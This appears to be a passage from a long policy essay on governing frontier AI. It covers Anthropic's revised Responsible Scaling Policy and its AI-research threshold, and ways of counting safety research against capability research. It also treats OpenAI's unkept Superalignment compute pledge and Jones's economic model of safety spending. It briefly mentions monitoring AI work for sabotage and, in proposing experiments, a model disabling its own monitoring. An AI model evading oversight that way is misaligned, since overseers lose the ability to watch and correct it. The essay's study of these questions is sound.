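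Tegmark and his co-authors partly allow for this. Their constant covers only one attempt to control a powerful system, and they expect the chance of keeping control to shrink with each attempt. If the attempts are independent, even a risk of 3 in 100,000 per attempt adds up to about 3% over a thousand attempts. They think wise policy could reduce how often people take the risk.

Delay also does less good if only one company waits, because a competitor may build the same system a few months later with weaker safeguards. This is a serious objection to asking a single company to stop, but a much weaker one to a rule that binds all companies. Even without a ban, Tegmark's demand could do some good if companies had to publish their estimates and the assumptions behind them. Outsiders could then see whether a low estimate came from evidence or from confidence in the company's own staff.

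### Rules that produce evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" that arises because AI capabilities change faster than anyone can collect and assess evidence about their effects. According to the report, the dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is most limited. The report leaves the choice of policy to governments.

Casper and colleagues think the dilemma is weaker if substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, is separated from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, though not a decisive one. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because these rules produce the missing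 information.

They list 15 such measures, including registering frontier models, assessing their risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. In February 2025 they judged that the European Union had nine fully in place, while the United States and Britain each had one, a government institute that studies AI. Later in 2025, Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53, which mostly requires large developers to publish and report information rather than limiting what they build.

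Without rules that require developers to document their risks, a company has a reason not to look too closely at the dangers of its own systems. Lawyers commonly warn that an engineer who describes a flaw in an email may give a future opponent the evidence to win a lawsuit. If every developer has to document its risks and courts can compare the documents, a company that looked carefully is in a better position than one that did not.

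The main drawback is the burden on developers. Casper and colleagues reply that the biggest companies have already promised to do the most demanding items on the list. Smaller companies have made no such promises, but a government could reasonably exempt them. Another worry is that documents written to provide information will later be used to justify restrictions. That may well happen, but the documents are meant to support restrictions if they show a real danger.

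Casper and colleagues also accuse some advocates of evidence-based policy of using it to delay action. Tobacco companies did this for decades. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". Industries used similar arguments about acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. For AI, Casper and colleagues aim the accusation partly at a 2024 article in which 17 researchers wrote that "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence. Five of them had business ties that the article did not disclose, and one was Meta's vice-president for AI research.

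Undisclosed interests are a good reason to read an argument more carefully, but they don't make it wrong. The same researchers and three others published a fuller proposal in July 2025, with a statement of outside interests. They now want governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more about their safety practices, track harm after release, and protect researchers who probe AI models in good faith from bans and lawsuits. This is close to what Casper and colleagues want. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much evidence a government needs before it forbids something.

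The White House has been more sceptical of early rules. Vice-President JD Vance argued in Paris in February 2025 that too much regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that the administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. The administration argues that rules based on guesses would burden American companies and could make the country lose its lead. This worry is reasonable for bans and licences but much less convincing for disclosure rules, because self-policing leaves most of the evidence inside the companies, so future rules would also be based on guesses. The White House may have partly accepted this. Amodei writes that its recent Accord on Super Intelligence called for steps similar to his own proposal for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside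 a company with access similar to its staff's.

### Capability thresholds

Capability thresholds are a compromise between acting now and waiting. People who disagree about when AI will reach a dangerous ability can still agree in advance on the safeguards it will need once it does. Thresholds also require less advanced science, because testers only have to measure what a model can do, not how likely a disaster is.

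Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was built on this idea. It set safeguards for each capability level. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and 12 companies published or updated one in 2025.

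The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relied heavily on measurement. It required Anthropic to keep a sixfold buffer between its current models and a dangerous threshold, measured in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large it should be. The company also admitted on its policy page that it had run some tests without basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model.

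In May 2025 Anthropic introduced the stricter safeguards it had planned for models that might help with chemical or biological weapons. They included filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and better protection against theft of the model. The company could not show whether its models had crossed the threshold for these safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution. In terms of the worked example, it ran the safeguard while the study continued. Anthropic described the cost to its business as reasonable.

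Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other developers and governments to act too. "We cannot rule it out" was enough to justify a filter on Anthropic's own products, but it did not persuade anyone else to act.

The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research was even harder to assess. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and that its judgements were more subjective than it would like.

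### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

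Anthropic's main reason is competition. If a careful developer pauses and others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses influence and the ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also thinks a single company can't achieve some of the strictest safeguards. It cites a RAND report that found security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

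Under the old policy, a test result could oblige Anthropic to stop, but now it leads mainly to disclosure and to safeguards the company already plans. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on how much risk remains after its safeguards, whether its models have crossed a threshold, and why it thinks the benefits justify continuing. Outside experts must review the report if it covers the most capable models and leaves out important information. The policy now calls for a "strong argument" instead of specifying which tests are decisive, and Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what makes an argument strong.

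Under its new policy, Anthropic still has a duty to delay in two situations. In the first, it has, or is about to have, a model past the AI research threshold, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and cannot argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument while its own safeguards fall short of theirs. Both require good evidence about other companies' unreleased models or safeguards, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack enough information. Anthropic had reason to hold back under the old policy when it was unsure about its own model, but now being unsure about its rivals can release it from the duty to delay.

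Anthropic has since clarified that it remains free to pause in other cases. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), the company writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing. This is a statement of intent, and outsiders cannot hold the company to it as they could to a promise.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as dropping a pledge to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly but argues that the company broke promises that other people had relied on. In a second essay, he calls the new policy a plan rather than a set of commitments, and says it depends on trust.

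The criticism seems fair, although Anthropic's reasons have some merit. Poor tests explain why it stopped naming exact tests in advance, but not why it dropped its commitment to pause. It had already shown, when it was unsure about the risks from biological weapons, that a company can respond to doubt by adding safeguards. It dropped the commitment because of competition, which better measurement would not have removed.

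### A threshold met by expectation

The threshold for AI research came up again within months. Under Version 3.4, it is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the company were to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies effective compute by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 9 × 9, or 81.

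In August Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR read the unredacted report and calculated that the company's own figures implied 1.97. METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved on both sides leaned towards thinking it had not. METR's November estimate was 1.9, with a confidence interval extending well above and well below 2. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as thinking the threshold looked already crossed. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

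A speed-up of 1.97 is about as dangerous as one of 2, and no current method can distinguish them. If a policy changes at exactly 2, a small error in the estimate can change what the policy requires. Counting expected speed-ups is a sensible way around this, because benchmark results always arrive late. But outsiders find it much harder to check a forecast than a trend. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not state which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. The company also withheld its forecasts from the public version of METR's findings. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster.

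Meeting the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to stop anything. Its plans for this stage include recording all its critical AI development work, using AI to search the records for sabotage and security threats, and trying to break its own safeguards more thoroughly than outside testers do. Declaring the threshold met would probably have been harder if it had required a pause.

Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Amodei's outline for a law, published in November alongside proposals to slow frontier development, would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. Such a law should also specify in advance what happens when tests are inconclusive, as they often are. The worked example suggests that when safeguards are cheap to run and easy to remove,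 the developer should use them while the evaluators investigate further, and drop them if the evaluators show that the danger is not real.

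## How much safety research there is compared with capability research

Hassabis asked for about ten times more effort on safety. Acting on that requires knowing roughly how much effort there is now and how it compares with the effort to make AI more capable. People have tried counting researchers, publications, money and computing power, but each result depends heavily on what they include as safety research.

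### What counts as safety research

Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something its user doesn't want. It also makes the model a better product, because people pay for assistants that do what they ask. An engineer who spends a year on this could accurately call it either safety or capability research.

Suppose a hypothetical AI company has 1,000 technical staff. Thirty study whether models deceive people, 70 test for dangerous abilities and build filters, 100 protect the models from theft, and 200 train models to follow instructions. On the narrowest definition, 3% of the staff work on safety. The share rises to 10% if the definition also includes the staff who test models and build filters, 20% if it includes security staff as well, and 40% if it also includes those who train models to follow instructions.

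In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to distinguish safety research from capability research by measurement. If scores on a safety benchmark mostly rise with general ability, a company can raise its score by training a bigger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which they call "safetywashing".

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Models that do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others, so a statistical method called principal component analysis can combine the 12 results into a single ability score. That score captured about 71% of the variation among the models. They then ranked the models by ability and by their results on a safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed with Spearman's correlation:

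$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two rankings of five models differ only in the order of the top two and the order of the bottom two, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 0.8, or 80%.

Two common alignment benchmarks followed general ability about as closely as ordinary capability benchmarks follow one another. MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that an AI model grades, had a correlation of 78.7% with general ability. Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, had a correlation of 62.1%. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues count anything below 40% as low.

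This is a good reason to distrust a company that offers such a score as evidence of safety, but it is less useful for counting safety research. Both benchmarks measure which answers people like, and someone who studies deception by AI systems would probably not accept that as a measure of their work. Scores on a test of hacking skill would correlate very strongly with general ability, because hacking is an ability, yet running the test is safety research. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

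More recent proposals classify the work itself. Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) would count any use of computing power as capability research if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer. They want outsiders to be able to verify a slowdown, so they try to prevent companies from relabeling capability research as safety research. They admit that the line is hard to define and has many edge cases. Anthropic's rule is looser. According to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, the company treats computing as capability work if it advances safety and capability equally, so work that improves capability can still count as safety research if it mostly helps safety.

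The strict rule, which excludes work that also makes models more useful, is sensible for enforcing a slowdown, but it undercounts safety research. For example, it would exclude all work on getting models to admit when they don't know something, because that would both reduce harm and make the models more useful.

### Counting people

The widest count of the AI safety field, from September 2025, found the equivalent of about 1,100 people working full time. About 600 were in technical research and 500 in other work, such as policy and advocacy. A similar count in 2022 found about 300 in technical research and 100 in other work.

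The 2025 count covered 70 technical organisations and 49 others. The person who compiled it checked each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and recent publications, then made an intuitive guess at its size. Readers found that one organisation appeared twice and that Google DeepMind's safety team, entered as 30 people, probably had more than 40.

The estimates for past years have also risen with each revision. The 2022 version showed fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, and the 2025 version showed more than 100. Part of the increase arises because the 2025 version assumes every organisation has always been its present size, and part because it includes organisations that the earlier version missed. One reader calculated that if the 2025 version misses as many, the true total could be 50% to 100% higher.

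Technical AI safety research appears to have grown by about 26% a year between 2022 and 2025, and non-technical safety work by about 71% a year, though some of the increase comes from better counting. The companies that build AI have also grown quickly, with OpenAI going from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025.

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, March 2026), the columnist Parmy Olson tried to find out how many people work on safety at four leading AI companies (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI). The companies declined to give her numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Mint's reprint of her column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports that the search found 373 people working full time on safety,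 or about 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic employed 119 of the 373.

Glass.ai used a wide definition that included people on temporary fellowships, people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", and people who take part in bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. Some of the 373 may therefore not be employees. The search would also have missed anyone whose public profile does not mention safety.

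The 11,000 employees include salespeople, lawyers and accountants, so 3.4% is not the share of researchers who work on safety. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in early March 2026, while sales and related jobs made up 31% and 28%. If 12% of the 11,000 employees were researchers, there would be 1,320 of them, and the 373 safety staff would equal 28% of that number. This is probably much too high, because vacancies are a poor guide to existing staff and many of the 373 may not be researchers. The true share probably lies between 3.4% and 28%.

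### The companies' reply

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson that her numbers were too low, but again declined to give their own. Anthropic said it had built safety into all its key teams instead of keeping it in one department, and that her figure of 119 "materially understates" how many of its people work on reducing risks from advanced AI. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing, and Google DeepMind said it had an extensive team across the company. xAI did not reply.

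The objection is reasonable and could change the estimate a lot. If 1,000 engineers at Anthropic each spent a tenth of their time on safety, they would add 100 full-time equivalents and nearly double Olson's figure for the company. But the same method would also have to subtract the hours that safety staff spend improving products. A company could settle the question with fairly little effort by asking a random sample of its staff how they spent last week and publishing the answers.

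Reorganisations can make it even harder for outsiders to count safety researchers. In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations under a new vice-president as its head of safety left, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). The merger could bring safety researchers closer to the people who train the models or make their work easier to neglect, and a search of job titles would not show which had happened.

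### Counting publications

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) classified 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021 and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index since 2023. Finke used a Google model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. A publication counted as safety research if its estimated probability of being about safety was at least 50%.

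The share of safety publications rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly fell at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety. The three companies' 90% confidence intervals overlap or nearly do, so the data do not support a firm ranking.

The fall at Anthropic may come partly from the method. A reader of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* noticed that the program did not search Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company puts many of its safety posts. Finke also suggests that Anthropic's product teams may have started to publish more.

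Another reader raised a more serious problem. AI companies seldom publish the research that makes their best models more capable, because it would help competitors, but many are happy to publish safety work. Suppose a company finishes 100 projects, 10 of them about safety. If it publishes 8 of those 10 and only 12 of the other 90, safety makes up 40% of its publications but 10% of its research. Google DeepMind has a bias in the other direction because it does a great deal of scientific research that it can safely publish. Each of these papers lowers its safety share, even though the work may have nothing to do with frontier models.

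Finke expected successful capability research to appear after about six months, but the reader replied that the companies rarely share it. The study also gives a short post the same weight as a paper that took ten people a year. Publication shares are therefore a poor measure of how a company divides its effort, though they might show a change within one company if its publishing habits stayed the same.

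### Counting money

Private donors will probably give about $1.8 billion to AI safety in 2026, more than three times the roughly $550 million they gave in 2025. Nearly all of it comes from five funders:

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
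| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Longview mainly advises wealthy donors. The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

These figures are rough. Longview's figure for 2026 is double what it moved in the first half of the year. Coefficient's total for 2025 covers only public grants, so part of its apparent growth may not be real. Some money appears twice because one funder gives it to another to distribute. The figures also include money for policy work and for training newcomers, and the OpenAI Foundation's programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. The total for technical research alone would be much smaller.

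The total also omits government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and the companies' own safety work, which could well exceed all the donations. Anthropic's accounts allow a very rough estimate of how much computing one company devotes to safety. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Some of that went on serving customers. In a sample week in July, about 6% of Anthropic's research computing went to safety. If that week was typical and half the spending went on AI research, safety research used about $270 million of computing in six months, or over $500 million a year. That is about 30% of what all private donors will probably give.

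On the same assumptions, Anthropic's other AI research uses about $8.4 billion of computing a year. Anthropic would then be spending more than four times as much on computing for capability research as all private donors together give to safety. The assumption that research takes half of Anthropic's computing is a guess. If it took only a quarter, both of Anthropic's figures would be half as large.

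### Why the ratios differ so much

People often say that capability research gets 100, 1,000 or even 10,000 times as much money as safety research. These ratios can differ a hundredfold even when people agree on the facts, because people compare different measures of spending.

If each of the 119 Anthropic safety staff in Olson's count cost the company $500,000 a year, an invented figure, the total would be about $60 million a year. The New York Times put Anthropic's agreements for chips, data centres and other computing capacity over ten years at up to $807 billion, The Indian Express reports.

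| Compared amounts | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Computing for other AI research, against computing for safety research | 16 to 1 |
| One year of all computing and infrastructure, against one year of safety pay | 300 to 1 |
| One year's share of the agreements, against one year of safety pay | 1,400 to 1 |
| The whole decade of agreements, against one year of safety pay | 14,000 to 1 |

The last ratio is wrong because it compares ten years of spending with one year. The two before it, like many of the ratios people repeat, are misleading because they include computing on the capability side but not on the safety side. By the estimate above, computing makes up about nine-tenths of what Anthropic spends on safety research, so leaving it out makes the safety effort look ten times smaller. These ratios also count every chip as used for capability research, when many are used to answer customers' questions.

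The ratio is larger still if safety research is compared with all the AI investment in the world. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 the leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories at Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. If so, including the chips those developers do not use would at least double the ratio.

The ratio depends just as much on what is counted as safety spending. Counting only donations omits the companies' own safety teams, while counting everything a company calls safety may include training models to follow instructions. The 16 to 1 ratio is the fairest in the table because it measures computing on both sides and excludes computing used to serve customers. But it comes from one week at one company, and the ratio for the whole industry could be much worse.

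The imbalance is still large. Even at 16 to 1, capability research gets about 94% of the computing power. But an argument that depends on a ratio of 10,000 to 1 is probably wrong, and anyone who wants to multiply the safety effort by ten should first check which numbers they are multiplying.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise about the balance between safety and capability research in July 2023, when it committed computing power to a new team called Superalignment. The team, led by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, was to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI said it would give this effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

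Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that the sentence could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. One person familiar with the team's work told Fortune that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%.

The pledge was also a share of only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. AI companies add computing power very quickly, so OpenAI could have kept its promise in full and still given the team a tiny share of its total by 2027. If the total tripled every year, the team's share on the most generous reading would be 20% in the first year, about 7% in the second, 2% in the third and less than 1% in the fourth. On the reading of 5% a year, it would fall from 5% to about 0.2%.

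OpenAI does not seem to have kept even that promise. In May 2024, less than a year after the announcement, Sutskever and Leike resigned and the company disbanded the team of about 25 people. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got close to 20%. It received much less, through the company's ordinary quarterly budget. When the team asked for extra chips between budgets, executives routinely refused. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

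Most of these sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. One disagreed, saying the team had struggled to get computing power from the start. They all spoke anonymously, but their account fits what Leike wrote publicly when he left, which was that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that crucial research was getting harder to do.

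According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on its oldest hardware. If so, OpenAI delivered at most a tenth of what it had pledged. The team published research on getting a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the lack of computing power had held back its more ambitious ideas.

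Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike's criticism by promising to raise their safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted to emphasize testing models under development over theoretical ways to make later models safe. That could be a sensible research choice, but it does not explain why the company had promised something else. Altman was vaguer when he told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

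### What companies disclose about computing power

Anthropic published figures in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Soni reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in the sample week went to safety. The share was 12% for research that AI systems carried out themselves.

These numbers are not directly comparable with those for OpenAI's team. The 6% is a share of research computing and covers safety work across Anthropic, while the 1% to 2% was one team's share of what seems to be all of OpenAI's computing. If research used half of that computing, the team's share of research computing was 2% to 4%. Other safety work at OpenAI would have added to that share.

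A single week is also a small sample. If a company starts a large training run on Monday, its safety share can fall that week even though its safety researchers have as many chips as before. Anthropic describes its figures as conservative, partly because of how it classifies work that serves both safety and capabilities. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company also cautions that computing is an imperfect measure, because some safety research relies more on human expertise. A person who spends a month reading a model's transcripts for signs of deception may use hardly any computing. Such work probably explains part of the low share, though the Superalignment team's complaints show that safety researchers do not always get the computing they ask for.

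Computing power is a useful measure because outsiders can check it. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as calling it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Anthropic plans to let embedded outside evaluators monitor measurements like these.

Dean and Larsen describe how such a check could work. A company would log every job on its chips, along with its owner, chip type, time, and code or data. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, then use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into categories such as capability research, other research and serving customers. It might publish the totals every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as having no effect on capabilities. An independent auditor would verify the result. The random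 sample is a good idea because readers could quickly see whether the company had counted instruction training as safety research.

They illustrate the result with an invented company that uses 64% of its computing for capability research, 4% for research that does not advance capabilities, and 4% for filters that watch for misuse. The rest serves customers or sits idle. The company could report that safety gets 4% of its computing, 6% of its research computing, or 8% of its computing if it counts the filters. All three figures would be true if all of the non-capability research was about safety, but some of it might not be.

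Dean and Larsen think an audit with extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6%, even if the company tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to show whether capability research had fallen from 66% of computing to 20%, as in their example of a slowdown. But if they mean six percentage points, the audit could not confirm a safety share of 6%, because the error could be as large as the share.

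An increase in the safety share would also not show that capability research had slowed. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of how much computing each activity should get. In the model, a company can take the extra computing for safety from its customers, who then get less service, while new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before.

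## How much safety research would be worth paying for

Safety gets about 6% of one company's research computing. Whether that is too little depends on what more safety work would achieve and what people would have to give up for it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) tries to work this out, starting from the value of about $10 million per life that American agencies use when they set safety rules.

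Valuing a life at $10 million means that people would each pay about $10 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of death. By the same reasoning, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head (about $85,000). Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit it, though he does not claim that 4% was the right amount.

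### Jones's model

Jones imagines a person who has an income and faces a single risk of extinction some years from now. She spends an amount *x* on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, *c*. She chooses *x* to maximise

$$u(c) + (1-\delta(x))\,\beta V$$

where *u*(*c*) is her satisfaction from consumption now, δ(*x*) is the probability of extinction, *V* is the value to her of the rest of her life, and β discounts the future slightly. At the best *x*, her last dollar does her as much good whether she spends it on safety or on herself. Rearranging that condition gives

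$$\frac{x}{c} = \eta \times \delta \times v$$

Here η is how strongly the risk responds to spending, δ is the size of the risk, and *v* is the value of her remaining life, measured in years of consumption.

Jones suggests cautious values for all three. He sets η at 0.01, so that 1% more spending cuts the risk by 0.01% of its size. Doubling the spending would then lower a 1% risk only to about 0.993%. He sets the risk at 1%. The average American consumes $56,000 a year, so a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of consumption. The result is

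$$0.01 \times 1\% \times 180 = 1.8\%$$

or about $1,000 per person. To check this, suppose she spends another 1%, or $10. The risk falls by one in a million, which at $10 million a life is worth exactly $10. The check works only if the $1,000 is her total spending over the whole period of danger. If she paid it every year for ten years, the extra 1% would cost her $100 and still buy only $10 worth of safety.

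The calculation leaves out people who are not yet born. Extinction would also kill the person in the model, so she is paying to protect her own remaining decades. Someone who cares nothing for future generations can therefore still want to spend a lot, and caring about them would increase *V*.

### The fuller results

Jones then replaces the fixed 0.01 with a curve that gives the risk at each level of spending. In his baseline, the risk is 1% and arrives in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP on safety would remove half of that removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP each year.

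| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

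More effective spending can lower the best amount, as in the row for 80%, because less money does the job.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations. He drew the risk from a range of 0% to 2% and the removable share from 0% to 100%, and varied the other main inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in 33.1% of them.

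The best amount is zero when even the first dollar does less good than a dollar of consumption. In the model this happens roughly when

$$\xi \times T \times W < 1$$

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, *T* is the number of years until the danger arrives, and *W* is what removing all of the removable risk would be worth, in years of income. At baseline this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the risk were a tenth as large, or spending a fifth as effective, the result would be below 1 and she should spend nothing.

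### A decade counted as a year

The large percentages seem too high when converted to dollars. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. In the model, this spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth $33,000, so each person would pay about four times what it is worth to them.

Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, but his model seems to count the consumption people give up over the ten-year payment period as if it were one year's. If the full decade is counted, even the first dollar of spending buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety at his baseline, and the best amount to spend is zero.

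Spending a lot can still be justified, but only if the risk is higher. With the units corrected and his other assumptions unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk is above about 2.4%. The best amount is 8.3% of GDP if the risk is 5%, and 15.8% if it is 10%. Those two risks match the medians in the surveys of AI researchers, although the surveys did not ask about the next ten years. The average from the simulations has the same units error and would also be much lower if corrected.

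Jones has said that his conclusion holds up under considerable uncertainty. He told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and that it should be at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. The simple calculation supports a smaller amount, since $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans is $340 billion in total, or $34 billion a year for a decade. The annual figure is still almost 20 times the roughly $1.8 billion that private donors will probably give this year.

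### The number nobody has measured

All these results depend on how much the risk falls for each dollar, which nobody has measured. Jones offers 0.01 as a plausible lower bound but gives no data for it. If the true figure is a tenth of that, the simple answer falls from 1.8% to 0.18%, or about $3.4 billion a year for the United States over a decade. Donors and AI companies together may already spend close to that. The formula can therefore show a huge shortfall or almost none, depending on the risk reduction assumed for each dollar.

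In his fuller model, η is typically around 0.2 at the best level of spending, about 20 times its value in his simple model.

Other estimates avoid the difficulty. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate how much people would pay to be certain that AI is safe. In their main example, people would give up 87.5% of all consumption, every year, forever, to eliminate a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Even for risks of about 1%, they would give up at least 10%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world underinvests colossally in safety research. But their calculation values the complete removal of the risk and doesn't account for how well spending works, so it doesn't show how much to pay for research whose effect is unknown.

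Gan does include the effect of safety work. When customers give up some computing power for it, the probability of catastrophe in his model falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. But he built the scenario from other people's judgements about risk and had to assume how well safety research works, so these figures are not measurements of its effect.

Practitioners' views also rest on judgement. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Amodei's belief that an extra year or two spent on alignment could "greatly reduce the risk". He knows the research well and may be right, but he gives no figure and would have trouble testing one.

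Researchers could measure the effect of safety spending on a small scale. A funder could give several teams different budgets to reduce the same bad behaviour in the same model, such as the model disabling its own monitoring, and have outsiders test the results. This would show whether ten times the money buys much more than twice the progress, which nobody knows now. It would still leave open how much a dollar reduces the risk of extinction.

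### Mitigation is wider than research

Jones asks how much to spend on mitigation, meaning anything that lowers the risk. Most of the 4% of GDP that Americans "spent" on Covid was output lost because restaurants closed and people stayed at home. Mitigating the risk from AI can also mean giving up output. In slides from August 2025, Jones lists slowing down and concentrating on narrow AI, such as systems for medical research, as possible strategies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. The cost would mostly come from products arriving later.

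Society can give up output very quickly, since a company needs no new experts to postpone a training run, but research needs people who know what to try. In his slides, Jones calls spending $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of American GDP, easy to justify. If all of it went to the roughly 1,100 people who worked full time on AI safety in 2025, each would have about $90 million a year. Some could put a few million dollars of computing power to good use, but hardly any could use $90 million well. A result from Jones's model is therefore a poor guide to a research budget, even if every input is right.

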